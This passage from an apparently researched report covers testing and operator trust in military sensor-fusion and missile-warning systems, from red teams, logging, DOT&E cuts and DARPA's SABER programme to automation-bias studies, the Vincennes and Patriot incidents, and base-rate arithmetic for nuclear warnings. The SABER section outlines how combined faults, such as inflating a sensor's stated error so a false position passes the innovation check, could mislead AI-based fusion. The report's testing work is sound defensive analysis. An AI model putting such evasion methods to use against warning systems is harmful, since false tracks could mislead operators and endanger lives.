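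In the third stage, testers disconnect sensors one at a time and then in groups. Completeness should fall only where coverage is lost, and the stated errors of the remaining tracks should grow. The display should distinguish an area with no aircraft from one that no sensor covers. Testers should also remove shared services, such as a network link or a common clock, because losing one can disable several sensors at once.

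An independent team then tries to mislead the system. Its members should not work for the developer or the programme office, and they need the design documents, since a serious opponent may have stolen them. They should work on a copy with no connection to live warning lines. If they fail, the system may still have weaknesses that they did not find in the time they had. The most informative result is often how long the operators believed the false picture before they noticed anything wrong.

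After that, the system enters service and monitoring takes over. Its logs need to contain enough to reconstruct any alert:

- the original measurements, with their sources and times
- the version of the software and of every model
- the settings, alignment corrections and trust scores in force
- each decision to join a measurement to a track or reject it
- what the operator's screen showed, and what the operator did

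Testers can verify a log by replaying it through the same software version and checking that the same alert appears. A language model may write something different each time, so the log must also keep the text the model originally produced. Storage limits rarely justify omitting data. The normal data flow in the Defense Innovation Unit's request is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, so a full record takes about 36 gigabytes a day, or 13 terabytes a year.

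### Estimating quality without ground truth

In war, enemy aircraft do not supply their true positions, so testers can't calculate most of the attributes directly. Each kind of test still has some use:

| Test | With ground truth | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Known good data | Scores for every attribute | Replaying an old recording shows whether an update has damaged the software |
| Injected faults | Which checks catch which faults | Testers can add faults to a copy of live data, because they know what they added even if they don't know the rest |
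| Loss of sensors | How far the picture degrades | Real outages show how the picture changes, but not which version was right |
| Independent team | Whether an informed opponent can mislead the system | The team can test new enemy methods, but only the ones it knows about |
| Monitoring | Actual error rates | Disagreements and unstable tracks, but not errors that every source shares |

The SIAP System Engineering Task Force notes that analysts can estimate most attributes by comparing units' pictures or by checking one unit's picture for consistency over time. Such comparisons can establish a minimum error but not a maximum. If two ships place the same aircraft 400 metres apart, at least one is off by 200 metres or more. Both could still be 5 kilometres off in the same direction even if they agree on its position.

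Analysts can estimate how many aircraft neither of two radars has tracked. Suppose one radar tracks 40 aircraft, the other tracks 30, and 24 appear in both sets. The first radar found 24 of the second one's 30, or 80 percent. If it found the same share of all aircraft, there are 40 / 0.8 = 50 of them. The two radars tracked 46 between them, which leaves about four unseen. This assumes the radars miss aircraft independently. Stealthy aircraft evade both, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate, but false tracks inflate the estimate.

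Friendly aircraft provide partial ground truth because their crews know where they are. A command can compare its fused picture with these known positions every day, but a good result may not carry over to enemy aircraft, which fly low, jam radars and don't transmit their positions.

### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is responsible for independent oversight of such tests. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons testing, including tests of the Sergeant York air-defence gun. The office reports to the defence secretary and to Congress but cannot stop a programme, according to *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* (Bertrand, 2025).

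On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. His memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, but a defence official told DefenseScoop that only 82 civilians worked there, so the order cut 76 percent of the civilian posts or 63 percent of the civilian staff.

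Some officials suspected another motive. About a month earlier, DOT&E had put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, on its oversight list. One official told Bertrand that the administration feared what independent testers might find. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". The timing fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it. Publishing the review could have strengthened the Pentagon's account, but Senator Warren's office (2026) said the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts as of May 2026.

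The effects are better documented. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff reported taking on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. When a support contract stopped, they lost access to central test data for about two months. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes and created an area for space and strategic warfare. That area could help with missile warning if the office can staff it.

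The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some left the list for reasons such as finished tests or cancellation. But the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route, and staff warned that the services could use this route to avoid testing. Staff also described gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and false signals that fusion software must withstand. GAO identified a risk but no case of a faulty system reaching troops. Hegseth has defended faster delivery in general terms: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This trade is doubtful for a warning system, because a fault that testers miss remains in the system during operations.

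Outsiders now have less access to the office's findings. On 30 July 2026 it restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports, which had often described shortcomings in major weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of US vulnerabilities. That risk is plausible for future reports, but the restriction comes late for the old ones because anyone could have copied them for years, and the watchdog group POGO (2026) keeps an archive. That archive is a good starting point for a buyer comparing a supplier's claims with independent results.

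### DARPA's search for a way to attack AI systems in tests

Most published attacks on AI took place in simulations or under controlled physical conditions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, therefore concludes in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The SABER programme aims to build a model "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, along with the tools and methods for operational tests.

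Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA that researchers know various ways to degrade AI systems but have not fully explored how an opponent could combine them. In fusion, two small faults may do more damage together than separately. For example, the innovation test may reject a false position unless the attacker has first inflated the sensor's stated error. A team that tests one fault at a time would miss that combination.

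ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* describes SABER as concentrating on autonomous ground and air vehicles that forces could field soon. Some of its methods, such as attacks on image recognition, should transfer to warning systems. But some weaknesses, such as double counting between command posts, are specific to networks that share tracks, and a warning programme would need its own red team to test for them.

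### Access and logs in the Army's new command system

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a defence technology company, leads a team developing a prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk".

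BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) describes a memo about the platform's security. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the platform did not log what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that needed review.

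Open access mainly threatens secrecy, but missing logs also undermine data integrity. Without them, if a track turned out to be wrong, investigators could not establish whether a user had altered it, and an intruder with a stolen password would look like any other user.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the normal development process had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which does not contradict Chiulli's findings about outside applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment had helped the Army rank and reduce the vulnerabilities. According to Collins (2025), the Army had resolved risks in an earlier version. These replies are partly credible, because an early assessment is meant to find flaws in a prototype. But they came from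 the developers and the buyer, and none is an independent retest.

By August 2026 the system combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported from an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, that every application now undergoes technical reviews and code scans, and that the scans continue during use. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Quarantine protects the other applications, but if the isolated one supplies tracks, the picture loses those tracks, and the display has to show the gap.

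Connection problems at Fort Irwin temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps while they learned to use their tablets. The outage was an unplanned test of losing a data source, and the Army could learn from it by comparing the soldiers' pictures before, during and after. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes the quality tested at the exercise as "decision speed at the operational level, at scale". Speed is easy to measure, but scoring the picture would require a record of where every vehicle really was. The Army could obtain that record at a training range because it controls both sides of the battle.

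Axios describes the scans, the quarantine and a simpler login, but not what the system now records about its users. Anyone judging whether the Army has fixed the logging can choose one alert from the exercise and ask the unit to show which data produced it, which software version processed the data, and who acted on the alert.

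## How operators' trust changes when data or automation fail

A log can record who acted on an alert, but not whether that person had good reason to believe it. Operators can accept output that is wrong or reject output that is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to the first mistake. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people keep to their own judgement even when the evidence favours the machine.

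Operators who become equally sceptical of every alert can make more mistakes. Suppose that 70 of a system's 100 alerts are right. An operator who accepts them all makes 30 mistakes. A wary operator who rejects half of them at random makes 50, by accepting 15 wrong alerts and rejecting 35 right ones. Operators make fewer mistakes only if they can tell which alerts to doubt, so an experiment on trust has to count both kinds of mistake.

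### Acting on alarms and staying calm without them

Warning systems are silent most of the time, and operators respond to the silence as well as to the alarms. Compliance means acting on an alarm. Reliance means staying calm when there is no alarm and doing other work instead of checking the raw data. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance only on how often silence means there is no threat.

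*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. The Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence risked errors of omission, since they could take the absence of a flag as a sign that the Minab record was sound.

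### False alarms do more damage than misses

If operators were perfectly rational, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student had to follow a drifting target on the top half of a screen with a joystick, and press a key whenever a gauge on the bottom half left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and it went out of range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

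One group had no aid. The other three had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. One group's aid was perfect. Another's caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and the last group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60 percent. The researchers told the students beforehand which kind of error to expect.

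| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Tracking error | d′ on the gauge | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 131 | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 98 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 243 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 182 | 2.61 | 0.88 |

The quantity d′ measures how well someone separates real failures from false ones, regardless of how readily that person presses the key:

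d′ = z(share of real failures reported) − z(share of other trials wrongly reported)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 3.03 corresponds to reporting 93.5 percent of failures and wrongly reporting a failure on 6.5 percent of other trials. A d′ of 2.04 corresponds to about 85 and 15 percent.

Dixon and colleagues' text gives a tracking error of 131 with the perfect aid and 98 without one, but describes the aid as a probable improvement. A higher number means worse tracking, so the two figures appear to be swapped, and the table reverses them.

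The false alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the aid that gave false ones, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect aid. But false alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave them was always right when it was silent, and students could have known this from the start, so they could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Instead, their tracking during the silent periods was worse than that of students with no aid, which implies they kept looking at the gauge.

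Misses had a narrower effect. Students with the miss-prone aid checked the gauge more and tracked less well, but they responded to alarms in 0.37 seconds, as fast as the group with the perfect aid.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice them at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the trial ends. People may then see the aid as generally unreliable, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. The number of interruptions may also have hurt tracking performance.

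Despite their distrust, the students accepted 35 percent of the false alarms, about 11 of the 32. The group with the miss-prone aid was misled less often, accepting the aid's silence in only 5 percent of its misses.

The groups were small, with eight students in each except one, which had seven after the researchers excluded an outlier. Tracking did not differ statistically significantly between the two imperfect aids, so the claim that false alarms are worse than misses is well supported only for the gauge. In another experiment, with aids that were 55 to 100 percent reliable, misses also slightly reduced compliance. The two kinds of dependence are clearly linked, but the strength of the link in each direction is uncertain.

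The problem is probably worse in missile warning than in this experiment. More than half of the alarms from the experiment's false-alarm-prone aid were correct, while missile warning has about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. The screen also flashed after each trial to show students whether they had answered correctly. If warning software hides a real track, nobody on the shift may ever find out, so operators could go on relying on the absence of alarms for years.

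These results measure how errors affect people's performance, not how much harm each error causes. A designer who raises the detection margin because "false alarms are worse than misses" could make operators calmer but also cause the system to miss a real missile.

Both imperfect aids left students worse off than no aid, which fits a common rule of thumb that aids start to help at about 70 percent reliability. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) attributes this figure to past analyses of many studies. Maven's reported accuracy of 60 percent in good conditions would fall below that threshold. Monfort cautions that the threshold is an average over very different tasks and needs more study before anyone applies it to finding vehicles on a battlefield. An aid that is right 60 percent of the time may still help an analyst who has an hour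 to check each detection but harm one who has ten seconds.

### Distrust that spreads to working sensors

An operator using a fused picture depends on many sources at once. If one fails, the sensible response seems to be to distrust it and keep using the rest. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice tested whether people do this. Their 36 participants watched two gauges while following a moving target in a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability.

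When a perfect aid ran beside an unreliable one, the participants tended to treat the two as a single unit, so they trusted the perfect aid less because of the other's errors. Psychologists call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust. Two aids may be too few to generalise from, so researchers later used four gauges with aids that were either 70 or 100 percent reliable, and varied how much information and feedback people received.

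The same habit can also lead operators to trust a poor sensor too much when it is shown beside several good ones. A fused display encourages this by presenting all tracks in the same style.

System-wide trust isn't always a mistake. If two sensors share software, a fault in one is evidence about the other. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared software is faulty. A sensor running faulty software shows a visible error on 80 percent of days, and one running sound software on 10 percent. Before anything goes wrong, the chance that sensor B will show an error on a given day is:

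0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%

Then sensor A shows an error. The chance that the shared software is faulty rises to:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 47%

The chance of an error from sensor B is now 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1, or about 43 percent, so an operator is right to trust B less after A's error. But if the two sensors have separate software and nothing else in common, A's error is not evidence about B, and B's chance of error stays at 17 percent.

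Operators can't make this distinction unless they know what the sensors share. A display that marks a sensor as faulty should therefore also show which other sensors use the same software, clock or survey. Laboratory participants didn't have this information, so they may have generalised partly because they reasonably guessed that two aids in one simulator had the same designer.

### Who follows wrong advice

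The largest experiment on military advice, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used defined features of an aircraft's shape to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each completed ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to look and with some features partly or wholly hidden.

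In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers told participants the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

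The curve shows who changes their mind, and the 25 percent includes people who switched to the right answer, so it doesn't directly show who makes mistakes. Background also explained little of what any individual did. The statistical model that included it had a pseudo-R² of about 0.01, where zero means no improvement over predicting the same rate for everyone. A commander therefore can predict very little about how an officer will treat an alert from the fact that the officer has taken a short AI course.

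### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves.

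| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted share doing so when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The third row is more useful for estimating risk, because it covers only trials in which the advice was wrong and is adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, trust in AI and AI background. The cadets still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

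The last row is less trustworthy because its number of trials doesn't match the description of the analysis. Kahn and colleagues take the row as evidence that both groups often rejected correct advice, and conclude that training which reduces automation bias may not affect algorithm aversion. They say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 percent of those rounds included AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. Random advice with two possible answers should contradict the first answer in about half of those, or 260, but the analysis includes 516.

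The closeness of 519 and 516 suggests that the analysis kept the trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. The same arithmetic gives about 1,580 trials for the public, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. If so, many of the people in the last row did not reject anything, because they had already given the correct answer and the AI confirmed it. The 44 and 45 percent figures should not serve as measures of aversion until someone recounts the data.

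The finding about wrong advice holds despite this problem, because changing a right answer to a wrong one has only one interpretation. The cadets also started with more right answers, so they had more that they could change to wrong ones.

Why the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI helped, but acknowledge that they did not test this. Their results give little support to the AI part of that explanation, because a person's AI background did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets may have differed because of general military training, West Point's selection process, or the three years of public experience with chatbots before they answered in 2025. The researchers argue that the later date matters little because the task depends on recognising wings and tails.

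### Explanations, reliability figures and displays

A supplier may offer to fix misplaced trust by explaining the system's outputs. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies of this approach with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Participants looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base, and used an automated aid to help them decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present.

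Participants in one study began by trusting an automated aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation restored trust and made people depend on the aid more, whether or not it was reliable. This is a concern for buyers of warning systems because an explanation can raise operators' confidence without improving their decisions.

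An explanation is useful if it helps the operator identify cases that are likely to be wrong. An operator told that "the classifier confuses fuel trucks with launchers in snow" can look for snow, whereas "the classifier considers many features and sometimes makes mistakes" applies equally to every alert. Reviews cited by Kahn and colleagues similarly found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify an output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

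The evidence is better for telling operators how reliable their automation is. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 participants a simulation of a device soldiers use to query a target's transponder. A reply identifies a friend. Without a reply, the device reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The researchers varied how often "unknown" meant an enemy and told half the participants the figure. Those who were told adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately.

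A reliability figure helps operators only if it is right. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to its accuracy, though Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of good calibration. Believing such a label is reasonable when testers vouch for it, but someone then has to check the integrity of the reliability figure, including its age and the conditions in which testers measured it.

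To find out whether a display improves decisions, a tester can show operators a mixture of right and wrong alerts, with the display and without it, and count how many of each they accept. The numbers below are invented:

| Display | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| A | 85% | 50% | 1.04 |
| B | 80% | 15% | 1.88 |

Display A has made operators more confident. They accept more right alerts and would probably say that the display helps them, but they also accept more wrong ones. Their ability to tell right alerts from wrong ones, measured by d′, has improved only with display B.

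None of these experiments tested a display of source quality, such as a trust score for each radar. Such a score could behave like either A or B, probably depending on whether it falls for the specific tracks that are wrong or only reflects the radar's usual reliability. A supplier who claims that its trust scores help operators should be able to produce this table with measured results from working operators.

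### How trust recovers

Operators can continue to distrust a system after its fault has been fixed. Research reviewed by Horowitz and Kahn indicates that people become more distrustful of a system after it fails, even if it is normally highly reliable. The Fort Sill studies suggest that explaining the failure can restore trust, but operators would probably regain trust on hearing that engineers had found the cause, whether or not the repair had worked. It is safer to also give them test results from the repaired version, including a replay of the data on which the old version failed.

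The time operators need to judge a repair from experience depends on the kind of error. Missile warning staff see thousands of false events a month, so they can notice a change in the false-alarm rate within days. They see only about five real events a month. To be 95 percent confident that a repaired system misses fewer than one real event in 100, they would need to see it detect about 300 in a row, which would take five years. Testing the system on recorded events can supply the same evidence in an afternoon, but only for the kinds of missile in the recordings.

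Trust can also recover too far. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. After a long run of correct alerts, operators have little reason to check them and little practice at checking. Commanders can counter this by regularly running exercises that include wrong tracks, on equipment not connected to live warning lines. Crews would then have recent experience of catching an error, and commanders would learn what share of the errors crews catch.

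These exercises are even more necessary because the experiments provide little evidence about how trust recovers. In the Illinois experiment, each aid made the same kind of error throughout, and neither aircraft survey measured what people did after an adviser failed and then improved.

### When the data are wrong and the software is right

In most of these experiments, the aid made mistakes but the underlying evidence was sound. The Illinois gauge always showed the true value, so a student who doubted an alarm could check the alarm against it. Checking the raw data was therefore the right habit, and the researchers could use it as the standard for judging trust.

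Corrupted data remove that standard. The operator of the misaligned missile unit near Tehran could have distrusted every automatic label on his screen, checked the airliner's bearing himself, and still have read the wrong bearing. An operator who responds to doubt by checking the same display more closely may become more confident in the error.

The aircraft surveys come closest to testing this. In the harder rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden and people could not verify the advice by eye. They changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in these rounds than in the others. The effect is small, and the data were visibly incomplete, whereas a false position or an old classification gives no such sign. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their main comparison because participants could not check the advice, so their results don't show how cadets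 behave in the situation that most resembles a corrupted feed.

A suitable experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could give crews a fused picture from an algorithm that works correctly but receives a feed that is two seconds late or rotated by a few degrees. Crews could also check an independent source, though this would take time. Researchers would measure how often crews check it, how long that takes, and whether they blame the right component. Without such a study, recommendations about trust and corrupted data rest on analogy with studies of faulty aids.

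### From students to crews under fire

The participants also limit what the results can show. Students in Illinois earned $9 an hour plus performance bonuses. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course marks and spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey. None of them faced a possible threat to their lives or had a superior waiting for an answer. They also decided alone, whereas a warning centre or a ship's combat team passes information through several people, each of whom can introduce or catch an error.

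The patterns that depend on attention probably carry over from the laboratory to combat, because crews under fire also have more tasks than they can attend to, and checking one display leaves less time for another. The measured rates transfer much less well. A cadet who follows wrong advice 8 percent of the time in a survey might do so more often when frightened and tired, or less often when a mistake would kill a fellow soldier.

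Research with military participants is growing, but much of it asks about attitudes, which are a weak guide to behaviour in a crisis. Studies summarised by Kahn and colleagues describe some military respondents as trusting AI in principle while holding conservative views about its use and oversight. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, moves closer to operational tasks. Similar work on current fusion tools would need serving warning crews, full shifts and injected faults. The cadets were only a few years from commanding soldiers but had not yet done so.

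### The Vincennes and a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, an automated air defence system that combines radar tracking with weapons control. The system's recorded data showed the airliner climbing on a normal civilian route, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain believed them.

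Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. They say Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. The crew certainly had correct data and reached the wrong conclusion. But rejection implies that they saw what the system showed and chose not to believe it. The altitude error doesn't fit that description, because the people who called out a falling altitude apparently thought they were reporting what their displays showed.

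Distrust and misreading need different remedies. A crew that distrusts a sound system needs evidence that it is reliable, but that evidence would not help a crew that misreads the system, because its members already believe they are following it. On the Vincennes, operators had to compare successive altitude numbers to judge whether an aircraft was climbing, in a noisy room during a gun battle. A display that works out the trend and shows "climbing" beside the track removes that step. The new label could also be wrong, but testers can check it beforehand.

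The data on the aircraft's identity were more confused than the altitude data. The ship received the airliner's civilian transponder code, but a crew member also reported a code associated with Iranian military aircraft. The Navy's investigators thought this second signal may have come from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. If so, a genuine signal was assigned to the wrong track (an association error), and the crew had some corrupted evidence alongside the sound altitude data. Believing that an Iranian fighter was attacking would then have made it easier for them to accept the misread altitude.

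No laboratory study reproduces this sequence. The closest parallel is that the students accepted a third of the false alarms even though they could have read the gauge. The students had up to 25 seconds and only one other task, while the Vincennes crew had a few minutes, several simultaneous threats, and an expectation of attack that each wrong report strengthened.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

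During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a US battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Patriot system had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles, and the battery crews acted on those classifications.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friend from enemy, and partly to an organisational practice of favouring the automated settings. The crews therefore complied partly because the Army had taught them to. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with the individual operator's bias. Training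 junior operators about automation bias would not change such procedures.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat rather than on identifying false alarms. The West Point results suggest that practice in identifying false alarms could matter, but participants there risked nothing by rejecting the advice, whereas a Patriot crew that rejects a correct missile warning may be killed within a minute.

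Base rates made the classifications less reliable than they looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendly aircraft pass a battery 10,000 times and enemy missiles approach it ten times. If the software recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, it will produce ten correct missile alerts and ten false ones. It will have classified 99.9 percent of objects correctly, but half of its missile alerts will be about friendly aircraft. A crew told only the first figure would have good reason to trust an alert and fire.

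In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University report, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare air defence incidents in the Army, which operates the Patriot, and the Navy, which operates Aegis. They conclude that automation bias can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and that organisations can reduce it through training, design and processes. Both services use highly automated systems to defend against fast-moving threats, so differences in how their crews use those systems are partly a matter of choice.

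The Vincennes crew did not set out to overrule Aegis, and the Patriot crews had little time or information with which to question their system, so these cases do not show that the Army trusts machines too much and the Navy too little. A service can test which way its own crews err by giving them the same exercise twice, once with an airliner that the software labels as a missile and once with a missile that it labels as an airliner. Crews that fire in both runs, or in neither, need better evidence of identity. Those that fire only in the first are following the label, and those that fire only in the second have found another way to tell the airliner from the missile.

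## Deciding how to act on a warning whose data may be wrong

A government warned of an attack by intercontinental nuclear missiles has about 15 minutes to decide how to respond, according to Hruby and Miller (2021) in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war, but a government that waits when the warning is true may lose missiles, communications or leaders before it can respond. Nobody can audit a database or realign a radar in 15 minutes, so officials have to decide beforehand how much weight to give a warning and what to do when its data are in doubt.

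### What one alarm is worth

The worth of an alarm depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs at all. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a real attack occurs in one hour out of 10 million, that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. In 10 million hours there will be one attack and 100 false alarms:

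chance that an alarm is real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 100) = 1%

Now add a second sensor of the same quality, and count a warning only when both sound the alarm in the same hour. If their errors are independent, a false warning occurs once in 10 billion hours. The last row of the table adds a common-cause failure, such as a fault in shared software, that sets off both sensors once per million hours:

| Arrangement | Attacks detected in 10 million hours | False warnings in 10 million hours | Chance that a warning is real |
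|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.98 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault once per million hours | 0.98 | 10 | 9% |

The shared fault occurs a tenth as often as one sensor's false alarms, yet it causes almost every false warning in the last row. For a warning to keep a 90 percent chance of being real, the shared fault could occur no more than once in about 93 million hours, or 10,000 years. No test can demonstrate a rate that low, because reaching 95 percent confidence would take some 30,000 years without a failure. Engineers have to find and remove the parts that the sensors share.

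The base rate of attack is uncertain too. Fifty years of satellite warning, or about 440,000 hours, have passed without a nuclear attack. At 95 percent confidence, that record is consistent with a rate as high as one attack in 150,000 hours. At that rate, an alarm from one sensor would be real about 40 percent of the time.

An attack is more likely in a crisis. If leaders estimate the rate at one attack in 10,000 hours, the same single alarm has a 91 percent chance of being real. But false alarms may also become more common, because sensors have more launches, aircraft and jamming to misread. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) points out that combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds of missiles in a day. If false alarms also become ten times as frequent, the chance that the alarm is real falls back to 50 percent. That chance therefore depends heavily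 on a judgement about the enemy's intentions, which sensors do not measure.

### Why two different kinds of sensor have to agree

The US military requires two different information sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. This rule, called dual phenomenology, relies mainly on infrared satellites and radars, which measure different physical effects. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a launch to two infrared satellites at once but produces no radar echo. A second satellite of the same type therefore adds less protection against false alarms than a radar does.

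The rule works only where the two kinds of sensor have overlapping coverage. Hayes analysed a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which the command released in redacted form in 2018 and may since have replaced. The instruction rates the infrared and radar systems separately, and either one is "green" if it covers at least 75 percent of the threatened area. Two green systems could therefore overlap in as little as half of that area. An assessor should ask for a map of the overlap, because an attack from outside it can trigger at most one kind of sensor, even if everything works.

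The instruction has a different policy for shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a region. Their flight times are so short that commanders accept more false reports in order to get warnings as fast as possible. This is sensible for troops who only have to take cover. But the regional and nuclear warning networks share satellites and a ground station, so a fault in this shared equipment could affect both. In peacetime, an operator in the regional network has to take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one, which saves seconds but removes a safeguard against releasing a report by accident.

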